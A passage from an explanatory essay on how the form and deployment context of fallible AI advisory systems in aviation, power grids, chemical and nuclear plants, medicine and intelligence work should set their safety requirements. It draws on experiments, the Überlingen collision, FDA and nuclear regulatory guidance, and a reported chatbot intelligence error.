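In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a way to help pilots earlier without giving them an answer. In a simulated Airbus A320, 32 professional pilots had to choose an airport when they could not continue as planned. Eight had a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distances, and another eight had the table with up to three recommended airports. Eight had "continuous support", which showed the table throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems in colour,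 such as a wet runway, but recommended nothing. The last eight had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the flight was due to land. The system recommended Hanover, which was nearby and had good ground connections. It did not consider that other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table, and they counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic.

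| Version of the system | Pilots who chose Hanover |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the increase with recommendations was statistically significant. Continuous support may be safer than recommendations, but the difference between six of eight and four of eight is too small to show it. Three of the eight pilots who had only recommendations ignored them at first to think for themselves, and two of those three were the only pilots in the group to think of the traffic.

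The colours misled pilots too. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wetness or did not mention it. Many who saw the red also thought the runways were safe but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had made Hanover look more attractive. Highlights can evidently have a strong effect, although the annotations in the Ohio State experiment hardly changed the nurses' ratings.

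Recommendations also saved less time than one might expect. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the plain table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this is weaker. Many pilots with both kinds had already picked Casablanca as their emergency destination, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who first saw the system during the emergency had to check the recommendation from the beginning.

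For a control room, this suggests that a display operators use every day may help more in an emergency than one that appears only when something goes wrong. The display's main benefit may not require AI, since 30 of the 32 pilots said that what helped most was the quick overview of information they normally have to collect from several places.

### A list of plans for a power grid

Power grid operators often have hours to choose a plan. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, developed GridOptions, a tool that offers them many plans at once. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator.

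The tool deals with overloaded lines. Operators can redirect power by opening or closing switches inside substations, which costs much less than paying power stations to change their output, but there are far too many possible combinations to explore by hand. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version, which covered nine substations in one part of the grid.

In the evening, the tool uses the next day's supply and demand forecasts to calculate line loads for every permitted switch arrangement, both with all equipment working and with any one element out of service. It keeps the arrangements that stay within the limits for long periods and combines them into full-day plans. To find different compromises, it repeats the search many times with different weights for line loads, the number of switching actions and the complexity of the arrangement. It then groups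 the plans by the substations they change and selects the best few from each group. The operator receives 20 to 30 plans with hourly loads and may choose among them using information the tool did not have.

A varied list of plans lets operators see what they would give up with each one. One plan might keep the busiest line at 92% of its limit with six switching actions, and another might keep it at 98% with one. An operator who expects a difficult day elsewhere on the grid could reasonably prefer the second plan, which a system that recommends only one plan might not have shown.

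Viebahn and colleagues report that the tool's plans were significantly better than those the operators already knew. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool showed even simple switching plans could reduce congestion by 10% to 20%. These results measure the quality of the plans, not whether the tool helps operators choose well. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that operators are less likely to trust a tool too much or too little if it gives evidence for and against several options. The argument is plausible, and the flight-planning researchers made a similar one, but neither group tested a list against a single recommendation. A project by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that tools of this kind were still used only in test environments or for limited support in control rooms.

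A list can also leave out the best plan, and an operator looking at 30 plans cannot tell that a better one is missing. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of searching for plans on a very congested day on the Dutch grid. It compared an evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeated variation and selection, with an exact method that finds every plan that no other permitted plan beats on all counts. The exact method found plans with few switching actions and no calculated overloads that the evolutionary search had missed. It took less than three minutes once the line loads had been calculated. The study did not test GridOptions itself, but the first version of GridOptions also searched by random sampling, which can miss good plans.

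The plans on such a list also share their assumptions. An error in the solar power forecast affects all 30 plans, so agreement among them is not evidence that the forecast is right. Calculating some of the plans from a second forecast would expose such an error better than adding ten more based on the first.

### Graded alarms and displayed confidence

An advisory system can also show how doubtful its output is. A graded alarm shows several levels of likelihood instead of just "alarm" or "no alarm". If the alarm in the earlier example and its quieter version use the same measurement with different cut-offs, designers can combine them into one alarm with two levels. The table shows the results for a million occasions.

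| Level | Real hazards | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| "Possible" | 250 | 39,960 | 0.6% |

An operator whose threshold for acting is 2% should respond only to "likely". At the earlier threshold of 0.5%, the operator should still respond to both levels, but the grade shows which of two simultaneous alarms to deal with first. Operators may treat "possible" as permission to do nothing, in which case they would be no better off than with the quieter alarm.

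In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested graded alarms, which used colours or spoken words to show how likely a problem was. Participants had to keep a moving target aligned while watching a set of numbers for signs of a problem. The alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks, and they did not necessarily add to the mental load. In the later cockpit experiments described above, however, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one.

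A display can instead give the system's confidence as a number or a trend. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 flight instructors who used an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Those who saw continuous updates of its confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to change their initial response when it was not working. Zhang and colleagues cite this among several experiments in which displayed confidence helped people decide when to rely on an aid, but add that the benefit depends on good calibration, which is often difficult to achieve. If the plant's program shows 95% confidence in diagnoses that are right only 60% of the time, the number makes its errors harder to catch.

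### Sets of possible answers

A prediction set lists every answer that the program cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. In the chemical plant, it might give two possible causes of the rising temperature instead of one. Engineers who want sets that miss the true cause at most 10% of the time can build them as follows:

1. They collect 99 past faults whose causes are known and which they did not use to develop the program.
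2. For each fault, they record the probability that the program gave to the true cause.
3. They rank these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose that it is 15%.
4. For a new fault, the display lists every cause to which the program gives at least 15%.

If the program gives 60% to a loss of cooling, 25% to an excess of B, 10% to a faulty thermometer and 5% to a broken stirrer, the operator sees only the first two. The true cause is one of these, and the operator knows to check the flow of B as well as the cooling water.

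The 90% guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new fault comes from the same mixture of faults as the 99 old ones, the probability given to its true cause is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 such probabilities. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the highest 90 and so reaching the cut-off. A poor program produces longer sets, however, and a set of eight causes may satisfy the guarantee without helping the operator choose an action.

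As with the conformal ranges described earlier, the guarantee doesn't hold when new faults differ from the old ones, or for kinds of fault missing from the program's list of causes. If the program spreads its probabilities so widely that no cause reaches 15%, the set is empty, and the display should show "I don't know".

Even when the guarantee holds, it is only an average over all faults. Suppose that 90 of every 100 faults are common ones, and that the sets include the true cause for 98% of the common faults but only 18% of the rare ones. The sets still include the true cause 90% of the time overall. Engineers can calculate a separate cut-off for each cause, but at an error rate of 10%, a cause with fewer than nine past examples has to be included in every set. The guarantee also averages over sets of all sizes, so a set with a single cause may be right less than 90% of the time, even though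 it looks like a firm diagnosis to the operator.

Experiments with ordinary people suggest that prediction sets help with some tasks. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The varying length apparently helped by showing people how hard each case was. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Dongping Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared the sets with displays of the AI's top answer or top few answers. The sets were no better for easy images, and sometimes worse. They helped most with images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were short. This is encouraging for unusual faults, but the formal guarantee does not cover such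 cases, and the participants were labelling pictures and did not have to run a plant at the same time.

### When there is time for only one instruction

All these ways of showing options and doubt take time to read. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time the action needs. If the vessel will reach its limit in 12 minutes and the standby pump takes two minutes to work, the operator has ten minutes to decide, which is enough to check two possible causes. The crews of two aircraft on a collision course may have well under a minute.

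Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Each aircraft's unit tracks signals from nearby aircraft, and if a collision threatens, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres. One crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. A list of options would be dangerous even if both crews had time to read it, because each crew might choose a manoeuvre that was sensible on its own and the aircraft could still collide.

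On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the events in its 2004 report. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot said that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the crew followed the controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions and repeated his order to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft therefore descended, and they collided at about 34,900 feet, 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

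Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, as the controller expected, it would have passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for which to follow when the two conflicted.

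The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, then made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to manoeuvre even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The accident is a strong argument against leaving operators to weigh conflicting advice in seconds, and it shows that doubting the machine is not always safer.

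Urgency alone does not justify giving the operator a single command. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) used a flight simulator to compare a display showing pilots where ice had formed with one showing them what to do about it. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require opposite responses. Accurate information helped pilots, but inaccurate information left them worse off than having no aid, and the harm was greater when it came as a command. The collision-avoidance system TCAS has an easier problem than an icing aid or a plant's diagnostic program. It works from a few measured quantities and chooses among a few manoeuvres, so engineers can test it on a very large number of simulated encounters. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet also usually does little harm.

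### Whether an instruction that must be obeyed is still advice

TCAS counts as an advisory system on most aircraft because it cannot move the controls. But the defence of fallible advice depends on the operator being able to recognise a bad instruction and reject it, and the precedence rule deliberately removes most of that freedom. Unless the exception for danger to the aircraft applies, an error in the instruction becomes an error in the flight path.

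Restricting an operator's choices can improve results. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,751 people did better on average when they had to choose from the set of answers the program suggested than when they could also choose an answer outside it. But operators restricted to the set will be wrong whenever it omits the right answer.

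An instruction that operators must obey is better classed as part of a manual safety function, like the written procedure for an emergency shutdown, because the system makes the decision and the operator only carries it out. US rules for medical software have also distinguished a single recommendation from a list of options. Plant managers who discipline staff for departing from a program's recommendations have turned advice into instructions, as the aviation rule did, but without the years of testing that preceded that rule. They should either let operators overrule the program without penalty or demand the same evidence of reliability that they would for an automatic shutdown.

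## How the place and purpose of use set the safety requirements

The evidence an advisory system needs depends on where people use it as well as on the form of its advice. Engineers may read "loss of cooling water" at a maintenance meeting and have a week to look into it. An operator may read the same words at night, with the vessel ten minutes from its limit. The circumstances in which people use a system are its deployment context, and six questions describe the parts that matter for safety:

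1. How long does the operator have to decide, compared with the time a check takes?
2. Can the operator undo the action?
3. What evidence is available that does not come from the system?
4. How bad is the worst outcome?
5. How skilled is the user, and how busy?
6. What protection remains if the operator follows bad advice?

A favorable condition of use can be worthless if another condition is unfavorable. For example, having an hour to decide does not help an operator check the advice if the only other gauge uses the same sensor as the advisory system. Being able to undo an action makes it safer only if someone notices the mistake. At Three Mile Island, the staff could have turned the emergency cooling water back up at any time, but their instruments did not clearly show that they needed to.

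### One program in three settings

The six answers can be turned into a limit on how often a system may be wrong. Let *w* be the share of diagnoses that are wrong, *m* the chance that the user acts on a wrong one, and *p* the chance that nothing then stops an accident. Wrong diagnoses cause accidents at a rate of *wmp* per diagnosis. If the plant will accept a rate no higher than *T*, the limit is

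*w* ≤ *T* / (*mp*).

The time available, the other evidence and the user's skill and workload mainly affect *m*. The protection, and the chance to undo a mistake, affect *p*. The worst outcome determines *T*. Suppose that a plant accepts one accident in 10,000 diagnoses and uses the same program in three settings, with these invented figures:

| Setting | Chance that the user acts on a wrong diagnosis | Chance that nothing stops the accident | Largest tolerable share of wrong diagnoses |
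|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers plan next month's maintenance | 10% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Operator handles a rising temperature, with the separate switch working | 40% | 1% | 2.5% |
| The same, with the switch away for repair | 40% | 100% | 0.025% |

A program that is wrong 2% of the time is safe enough for the first two settings, but its error rate is 80 times the limit for the third. In the maintenance office, even a program that was always wrong would meet the accident target, so the engineers can judge a program by whether it saves them work.

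The amount of evidence needed changes just as much. By the approximation used earlier for rare hazards, showing that a program is wrong less than 2.5% of the time takes about 120 test faults with no wrong diagnoses, and showing that it is wrong less than 0.025% of the time takes about 12,000. At five faults a month, the first test would take two years and the second 200.

This limit covers only accidents that begin with wrong advice. The plant still has to compare aided operators with unaided ones, who also make mistakes. In the third setting, those mistakes would also lead directly to an accident, so it is probably sensible to stop the reaction until the switch is back in service.

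### When medical advice escapes regulation

Regulators have to turn such differences into rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, a category that includes some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, which frees its developers from requirements such as FDA clearance before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

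1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
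4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any one of these criteria remains a device. The first two concern the type of data the software uses. For example, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The third excludes software that advises patients or their carers. The fourth is closest to the second premise of the defence of fallible advice, that operators can recognise bad advice in time.

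The FDA excludes critical, time-sensitive decisions under the fourth criterion because a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias because the user cannot adequately consider other information.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because having time to review advice does not guarantee a good review. The physicians in Pakistan had time to check, and planted errors still misled them. Reviewing the basis of a recommendation also does not provide independent evidence, because a program's explanation of its reasoning can be just as persuasive when the advice is wrong. The FDA's criteria also do not require clinicians to choose a treatment before they see the advice, a step that probably protected the physicians in London.

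### Ninety days or the next few hours

The FDA illustrates the exclusion with pairs of similar programs. In one pair, the first program uses a patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Doctors and patients use the estimate to plan and to decide together whether to go ahead. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for this program. The second program uses near real-time measurements to predict death during the operation or the hospital stay. It is meant to guide an immediate escalation of care, and it remains a device under FDA oversight.

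The six questions explain why the difference is reasonable. Before a transplant, a doctor who doubts the estimate can read the studies, ask a colleague or repeat a test. During the operation, a falsely low estimate may delay help that the patient needs within minutes, and a second opinion may arrive too late.

However, the two programs also use different data, and near real-time measurements could fail the first criterion even when nothing is urgent. Another pair of FDA examples better isolates the effect of time. A program that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but a program with the same functions cannot if it predicts such an event in the next 24 hours.

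Even here, the time a forecast covers is only a rough guide to the time available for the decision. A 24-hour warning might leave a doctor several hours to check it, while a one-year estimate might appear five minutes before a surgeon has to accept or refuse a donated organ. Covington, a law firm that analysed an earlier version of the guidance issued on January 6, points out that the FDA has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

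A hospital could determine whether a use is time-critical by timing clinicians in a trial as they review the basis of a recommendation. If the review takes six minutes and the decision has to be made within four, the use is time-critical, whatever the forecast covers. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the fourth criterion.

### One recommendation or a list

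The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software from the exemption if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The 2026 guidance keeps that interpretation of the law, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

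Critics thought the old approach too strict. According to Covington, developers seemed to need a list even when only one treatment made sense, and many believed the FDA had read more into the word "recommendations" than Congress intended. Some made a similar complaint about the exclusion of time-critical software, because the Act does not mention urgency. The FDA responded by moving that exclusion from the third criterion to the fourth, where the Act at least refers to independent review, but the practical result is the same.

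The new policy may also be too lenient, because the guidance gives no method for deciding when only one option is appropriate. If the software decides this wrongly, the clinician sees a single confident recommendation and no alternatives. Even skilled users may then follow it, as some of the airline pilots followed the computer's early suggestion.

A better condition than requiring a list of treatments would be evidence that the software can tell when a case has only one reasonable answer. Developers could test this on past cases in which specialists disagreed, and count how often the program still offered a single recommendation. Requiring a list is the weaker condition because padding it with poor treatments gives the clinician more to read and more ways to choose badly.

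The leniency is also less secure for developers than an exemption in law. The FDA has only said that it does not intend to enforce the requirements, and it can reverse this policy without an act of Congress. The agency still lists the January 2026 guidance as final.

### How nuclear regulators grade consequence and autonomy

Nuclear regulators start from what happens if the AI fails. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (UK ONR) and the United States (US NRC), places AI systems on a chart with four regions. One axis is how much a failure would matter for safety or security, and the other is how much the AI does without people.

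| Region | Effect of a failure | Role of the AI | What the regulators emphasise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal or none | Informs or assists people | Possibly more freedom to deploy |
| Two | Minimal or none | Operates with little or no human involvement | Keeping the model maintained, since people have less time to intervene |
| Three | Could be significant | Informs or assists people | Robust checks of every output before anyone acts on it |
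| Four | Could be significant | Operates with little or no human involvement | An AI that works properly, or sturdier systems that limit its failures |

The nuclear regulators describe the key distinction between regions three and four as whether people can verify the output within a reasonable time. An advisory system, such as a diagnostic program, would seem to belong in region one or three, but it may move from region three to region four when the operator has two minutes instead of two hours to verify its advice. The nuclear regulators and the FDA therefore reach much the same view of urgent advice.

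The regulators also warn that a system may look harmless because its failure has no direct effect on safety. In their example, an AI analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often. Each stop can cause the reactor to shut down, so the protection system has to work more often. If shutdowns rise from one a year to three, and the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000, the yearly chance of a failure when protection is needed triples, even though the protection system itself is unchanged. To identify the worst outcome, an assessor therefore has to trace the advice through every system that its errors could affect.

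The nuclear chart and the FDA's criteria cover different parts of the deployment context.

| Question | FDA criteria | Nuclear regulators' four regions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Yes, urgent decisions fail | Yes, through the time to verify |
| Can the action be undone? | No | No |
| Independent evidence | Partly, through review of the basis | Partly, through verification |
| Worst outcome | Only when the decision is also urgent | Yes |
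| Skill and workload | Professionals only, workload mainly through urgency | No, but the paper discusses training and complacency |
| Protection behind the operator | No | Yes, especially in region four |

The largest gap in the FDA's criteria is that they don't consider the severity of the outcome. Software that lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer can be exempt from device regulation because the doctor has time to think, even though a wrong choice could kill the patient. A plant that adopts the FDA's criteria should add criteria for severity and protection.

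The nuclear paper, which is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, considers an AI that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. It notes that no specific standard covers such a system. A regulator could reasonably expect the plant to apply existing control-room and software standards, look for gaps, and find ways to manage the remaining risk.

This is still broadly the position in the United States. In 2024 the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that could use clarification. An NRC page last reviewed on November 5, 2026 still presents that finding and the joint paper. It also describes new work with France and Germany on using language software in the regulators' own oversight, not on advice to operators. According to Communications of the ACM, a plant that wants to use AI in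 a safety-related application must either get the NRC's approval or document why the effect would be no more than minimal.

Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* criticizes the lack of AI-specific rules and quotes a former head of Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory calling a relaxed attitude to it dangerous. The title is exaggerated, since general safety rules still apply. The criticism is stronger for tools that a plant classes as having minimal effect, because the outcome depends on the plant's own description of how people will use them.

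### European rules for aviation and for high-risk AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how people and machines share the work. In its 2024 concept paper, level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works in a team with a person, and level 3 AI has more advanced autonomy. Level 1A systems help people gather and analyse information, and level 1B systems help them make decisions and choose actions. Together, levels 1A and 1B correspond closely to the first three of the four stages of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues described.

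Most advisory systems would therefore be at level 1, whether they help an airline plan tomorrow's fuel or a pilot choose a runway after an engine failure. The level alone does not determine how safe each system has to be, so EASA also considers how serious a failure would be. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on turning its guidance into more formal specifications.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November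 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias in law, but awareness of the bias is a weak remedy, since training in how to evaluate AI output did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from it. The article requires more when a system identifies people at a distance by face or other biometric features. In most cases, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This check is easier to audit than awareness, though two people who look at the same misleading screen may make the same mistake.

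All these rules begin with a description of the intended use. If people use the system differently, its grade may no longer mean much.

### An assistant for nuclear plants

In August 2026, the company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for commercial nuclear plants in the United States. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the two assistants that make up NIVA. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions in plain language from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant finds records of relevant events at other plants and answers users' questions about them.

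NIVA's purpose is modest. An engineer might ask what other plants did when a certain type of pump began to vibrate, read the answer and open the original event report. According to NEI Magazine, every answer includes citations so that the engineer can do this. The engineer usually has hours or days and can consult other records, and reading a report does not operate any equipment. NIVA's setting looks favourable on five of the six questions. The sixth, the worst possible outcome, is harder to judge because the engineer may be working on a pump that cools the reactor.

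The organisations behind NIVA also took time to introduce it. Plants tried it for six months, and *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists an oversight committee of eight organisations, including five plant operators. But the published descriptions of the launch give no error rate. NEI Magazine reports that testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but that is a strong conclusion to report without figures.

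The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which managed the NIVA project, is also developing an AI that answers questions about dismantling old plants. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026) reports that in early tests it answered 80% of questions chosen by experts correctly or partly correctly. Such a tool can be useful to someone planning work that will take years, because a wrong answer wastes an afternoon of reading, but not to an operator in the middle of an upset.

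NIVA's purpose is less clearly limited than its two assistants suggest. Austin lists decision support and safety compliance among the project's aims, along with finding documents. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as helping plant operators make better-informed decisions and solve problems. None of these accounts rules out any use, such as asking NIVA what to do during an alarm.

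A third assistant, for troubleshooting, was still in development at the launch, with a trial planned for later in 2026. According to NEI Magazine, it is expected to suggest possible points of failure and guide plant operators step by step through complex mechanical questions. It will also cite its sources so that engineers can check its advice against plant records before acting.

Citations protect against errors much better in a search than in a diagnosis. If NIVA reports that another plant replaced a bearing, the engineer can check this in the cited report. But if the troubleshooting assistant suggests that a bearing is failing in this plant's pump, the cited report may be genuine and still describe a different fault, so the engineer has to measure the vibration or open the pump. Citations also can't reveal a relevant report that the assistant failed to find.

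EPRI partly addresses this problem with TroubleBot, a separate troubleshooting chatbot that its members can already test. Czeszumska says it produces a table of evidence that supports or refutes a possible cause, with the document and page for each item. The table gives engineers a reason to look for contrary evidence. But because it draws on documents, it can include all the documented evidence and still miss what a thermometer would show.

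The people in charge of NIVA know that the troubleshooting assistant is a new use, and they have planned a separate trial for it. The fifth premise, that people use the system as its designers intended, is more likely to fail when a new use develops without anyone making such a decision.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Earlier in 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report indicated that it carried components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarises a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

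The full CNN article, reposted in nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), describes how the error spread:

1. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the material on board.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
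4. The military planned to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that military aircraft were in the air.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

At the first step, the chatbot's answer could have been useful even if the chatbot was often wrong, because an analyst could treat the answer as a lead and compare it with the manifest and the intercepted signals. By the fourth step, people were using the same answer to justify boarding a foreign ship by force, which nobody could undo if shooting began. The answers to most of the six questions had changed by then, even though the chatbot was the same.

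The third step did the most damage because it removed the signs that would have made readers cautious. Officers trust reports in the standard format and would reasonably assume that an analyst had checked the facts. They could not ask how reliable the chatbot was because they did not know one had been used.

People found the error and nobody boarded the ship, but they found it only at the last moment, after the false report had passed the analyst and everyone who planned the operation. The CNN account does not describe any routine check that was bound to catch it, so the episode is weak evidence that human oversight works. One source also told CNN that this was not the only such error since AI tools began to spread through the intelligence agencies. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how many false reports went unnoticed.

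The evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous, the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and the journalists could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was commercial. The article also does not mention an approved purpose for the chatbot, so the analyst may not have broken any rule. Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. The fifth premise cannot hold if nobody has defined the intended use.

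NIVA's users could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. An engineer might copy an answer into a work order without its citations. The technician would then see an instruction from a colleague, with no sign that it began as an AI summary of a report from another plant. A plant can reduce this risk by requiring staff to label AI output in any document and record who checked it and against what.

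### Who has to notice when the use changes

Use can drift from the stated purpose. Users may start asking a reference tool for urgent advice. Managers may move a system to a new place. In the nuclear regulators' example, a camera program that detects fires in an auxiliary building later seems attractive for a room full of safety equipment. The protection may also change while the users and the place stay the same, as when the chemical plant sends its temperature switch away for repair.

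The operator and the developer each see only part of the situation in which the tool is used. The operator knows how urgent a question is, but a busy operator is unlikely to stop and consider whether the tool was meant for it, and a run of good answers will make the next one seem safe too. The developer may be able to see what people ask, but not whether the plant has a working switch.

The FDA's four criteria all concern what the software is intended to do. They can prevent a developer from selling an unregulated program for emergencies, but they cannot stop a doctor from consulting the one-year transplant estimate in a crisis. The EU's AI Act also places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems, which must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. An organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's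 obligations, but someone there has to notice the change before the organisation can meet them.

Only the plant or hospital itself can answer all six questions. It should name one person who owns the description of how the system is used and has the authority to suspend that use. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend describing thoroughly what the AI is for, which tasks remain with people and how they can intervene. The description also needs limits specific enough for people to notice when use drifts beyond them, and "supports troubleshooting" is too vague for that. A more specific description, such as "for faults that leave at least an hour to decide, with the temperature switch in service and a second engineer on site", gives the owner three conditions to check.

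The owner can then tie the checks to changes that the plant already records. A request to take the switch out of service, cut a shift from two people to one or connect the program to new equipment should prompt a review of the advisory system. This would miss changes in habit, which are more likely to show up in the program's logs. If the share of questions asked within half an hour of an alarm rose from 2% in the first month to 10% in the sixth, operators have probably begun to rely on a reference tool during upsets.

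If operators use the tool in urgent situations, the owner should find out why before forbidding it. Operators may be turning to the tool because the alarm display is confusing or the paper procedures take too long to find, and a ban would leave them with the same problem and less help. The plant could improve the display or the procedures, or it could test the tool for urgent use, which would require a much stricter limit on wrong answers.

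## Architectures that keep advice separate from protection

The case for using fallible advice assumes that something independent will prevent an accident if the operator and the advisory system both go wrong. In the chemical plant, this is the switch that cuts off the reactants at the temperature limit. The way engineers connect the switch, the advisory system and the operator can preserve or weaken this protection. US regulators faced the same problem in the early 1980s with the safety parameter display, the console they required in nuclear control rooms after the accident at Three Mile Island.

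### A display that operators could do without

The NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1983) required the display to be close to the operators and to continuously show information on control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, the integrity of the cooling circuit, radioactivity, and conditions inside the containment building. Each plant chose the exact measurements and justified them in a written safety analysis. The display's main purpose was to help operators decide in an emergency whether they had to act to protect the core.

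Despite this purpose, the NRC set low reliability requirements for the display. It did not have to meet the single-failure criterion, under which a system must keep working after any one component fails, or the standards for Class 1E, the electrical equipment that reactor safety systems depend on. The plant also did not have to show that the display would survive an earthquake. The NRC reasoned that the display only added to the normal control-room instruments, which already had to give operators the information they needed in an accident. If the display failed, operators would lose a convenient summary but could still read the instruments.

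In return, plants had to isolate the display so that it could not interfere electrically with safety equipment or its sensors. They also had to write procedures for judging the state of the plant with and without the display, and to train operators to handle accidents both ways, because regular use of a system can make operators worse at working without it.

These rules are still a good model for an advisory system, but they have two weaknesses. The isolation rule prevents the display from disturbing a safety sensor but still lets the display use its readings. A sensor stuck at a normal value could therefore both prevent a safety system from acting and make the display look normal to operators. The NRC also weakened its own reasoning by suggesting that a plant with a good display might not need large changes to its control room. If a plant keeps a confusing panel because the display makes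 up for it, the display is no longer an extra, and an earthquake that disables it would leave operators with only the confusing panel.

### Six usage levels for AI

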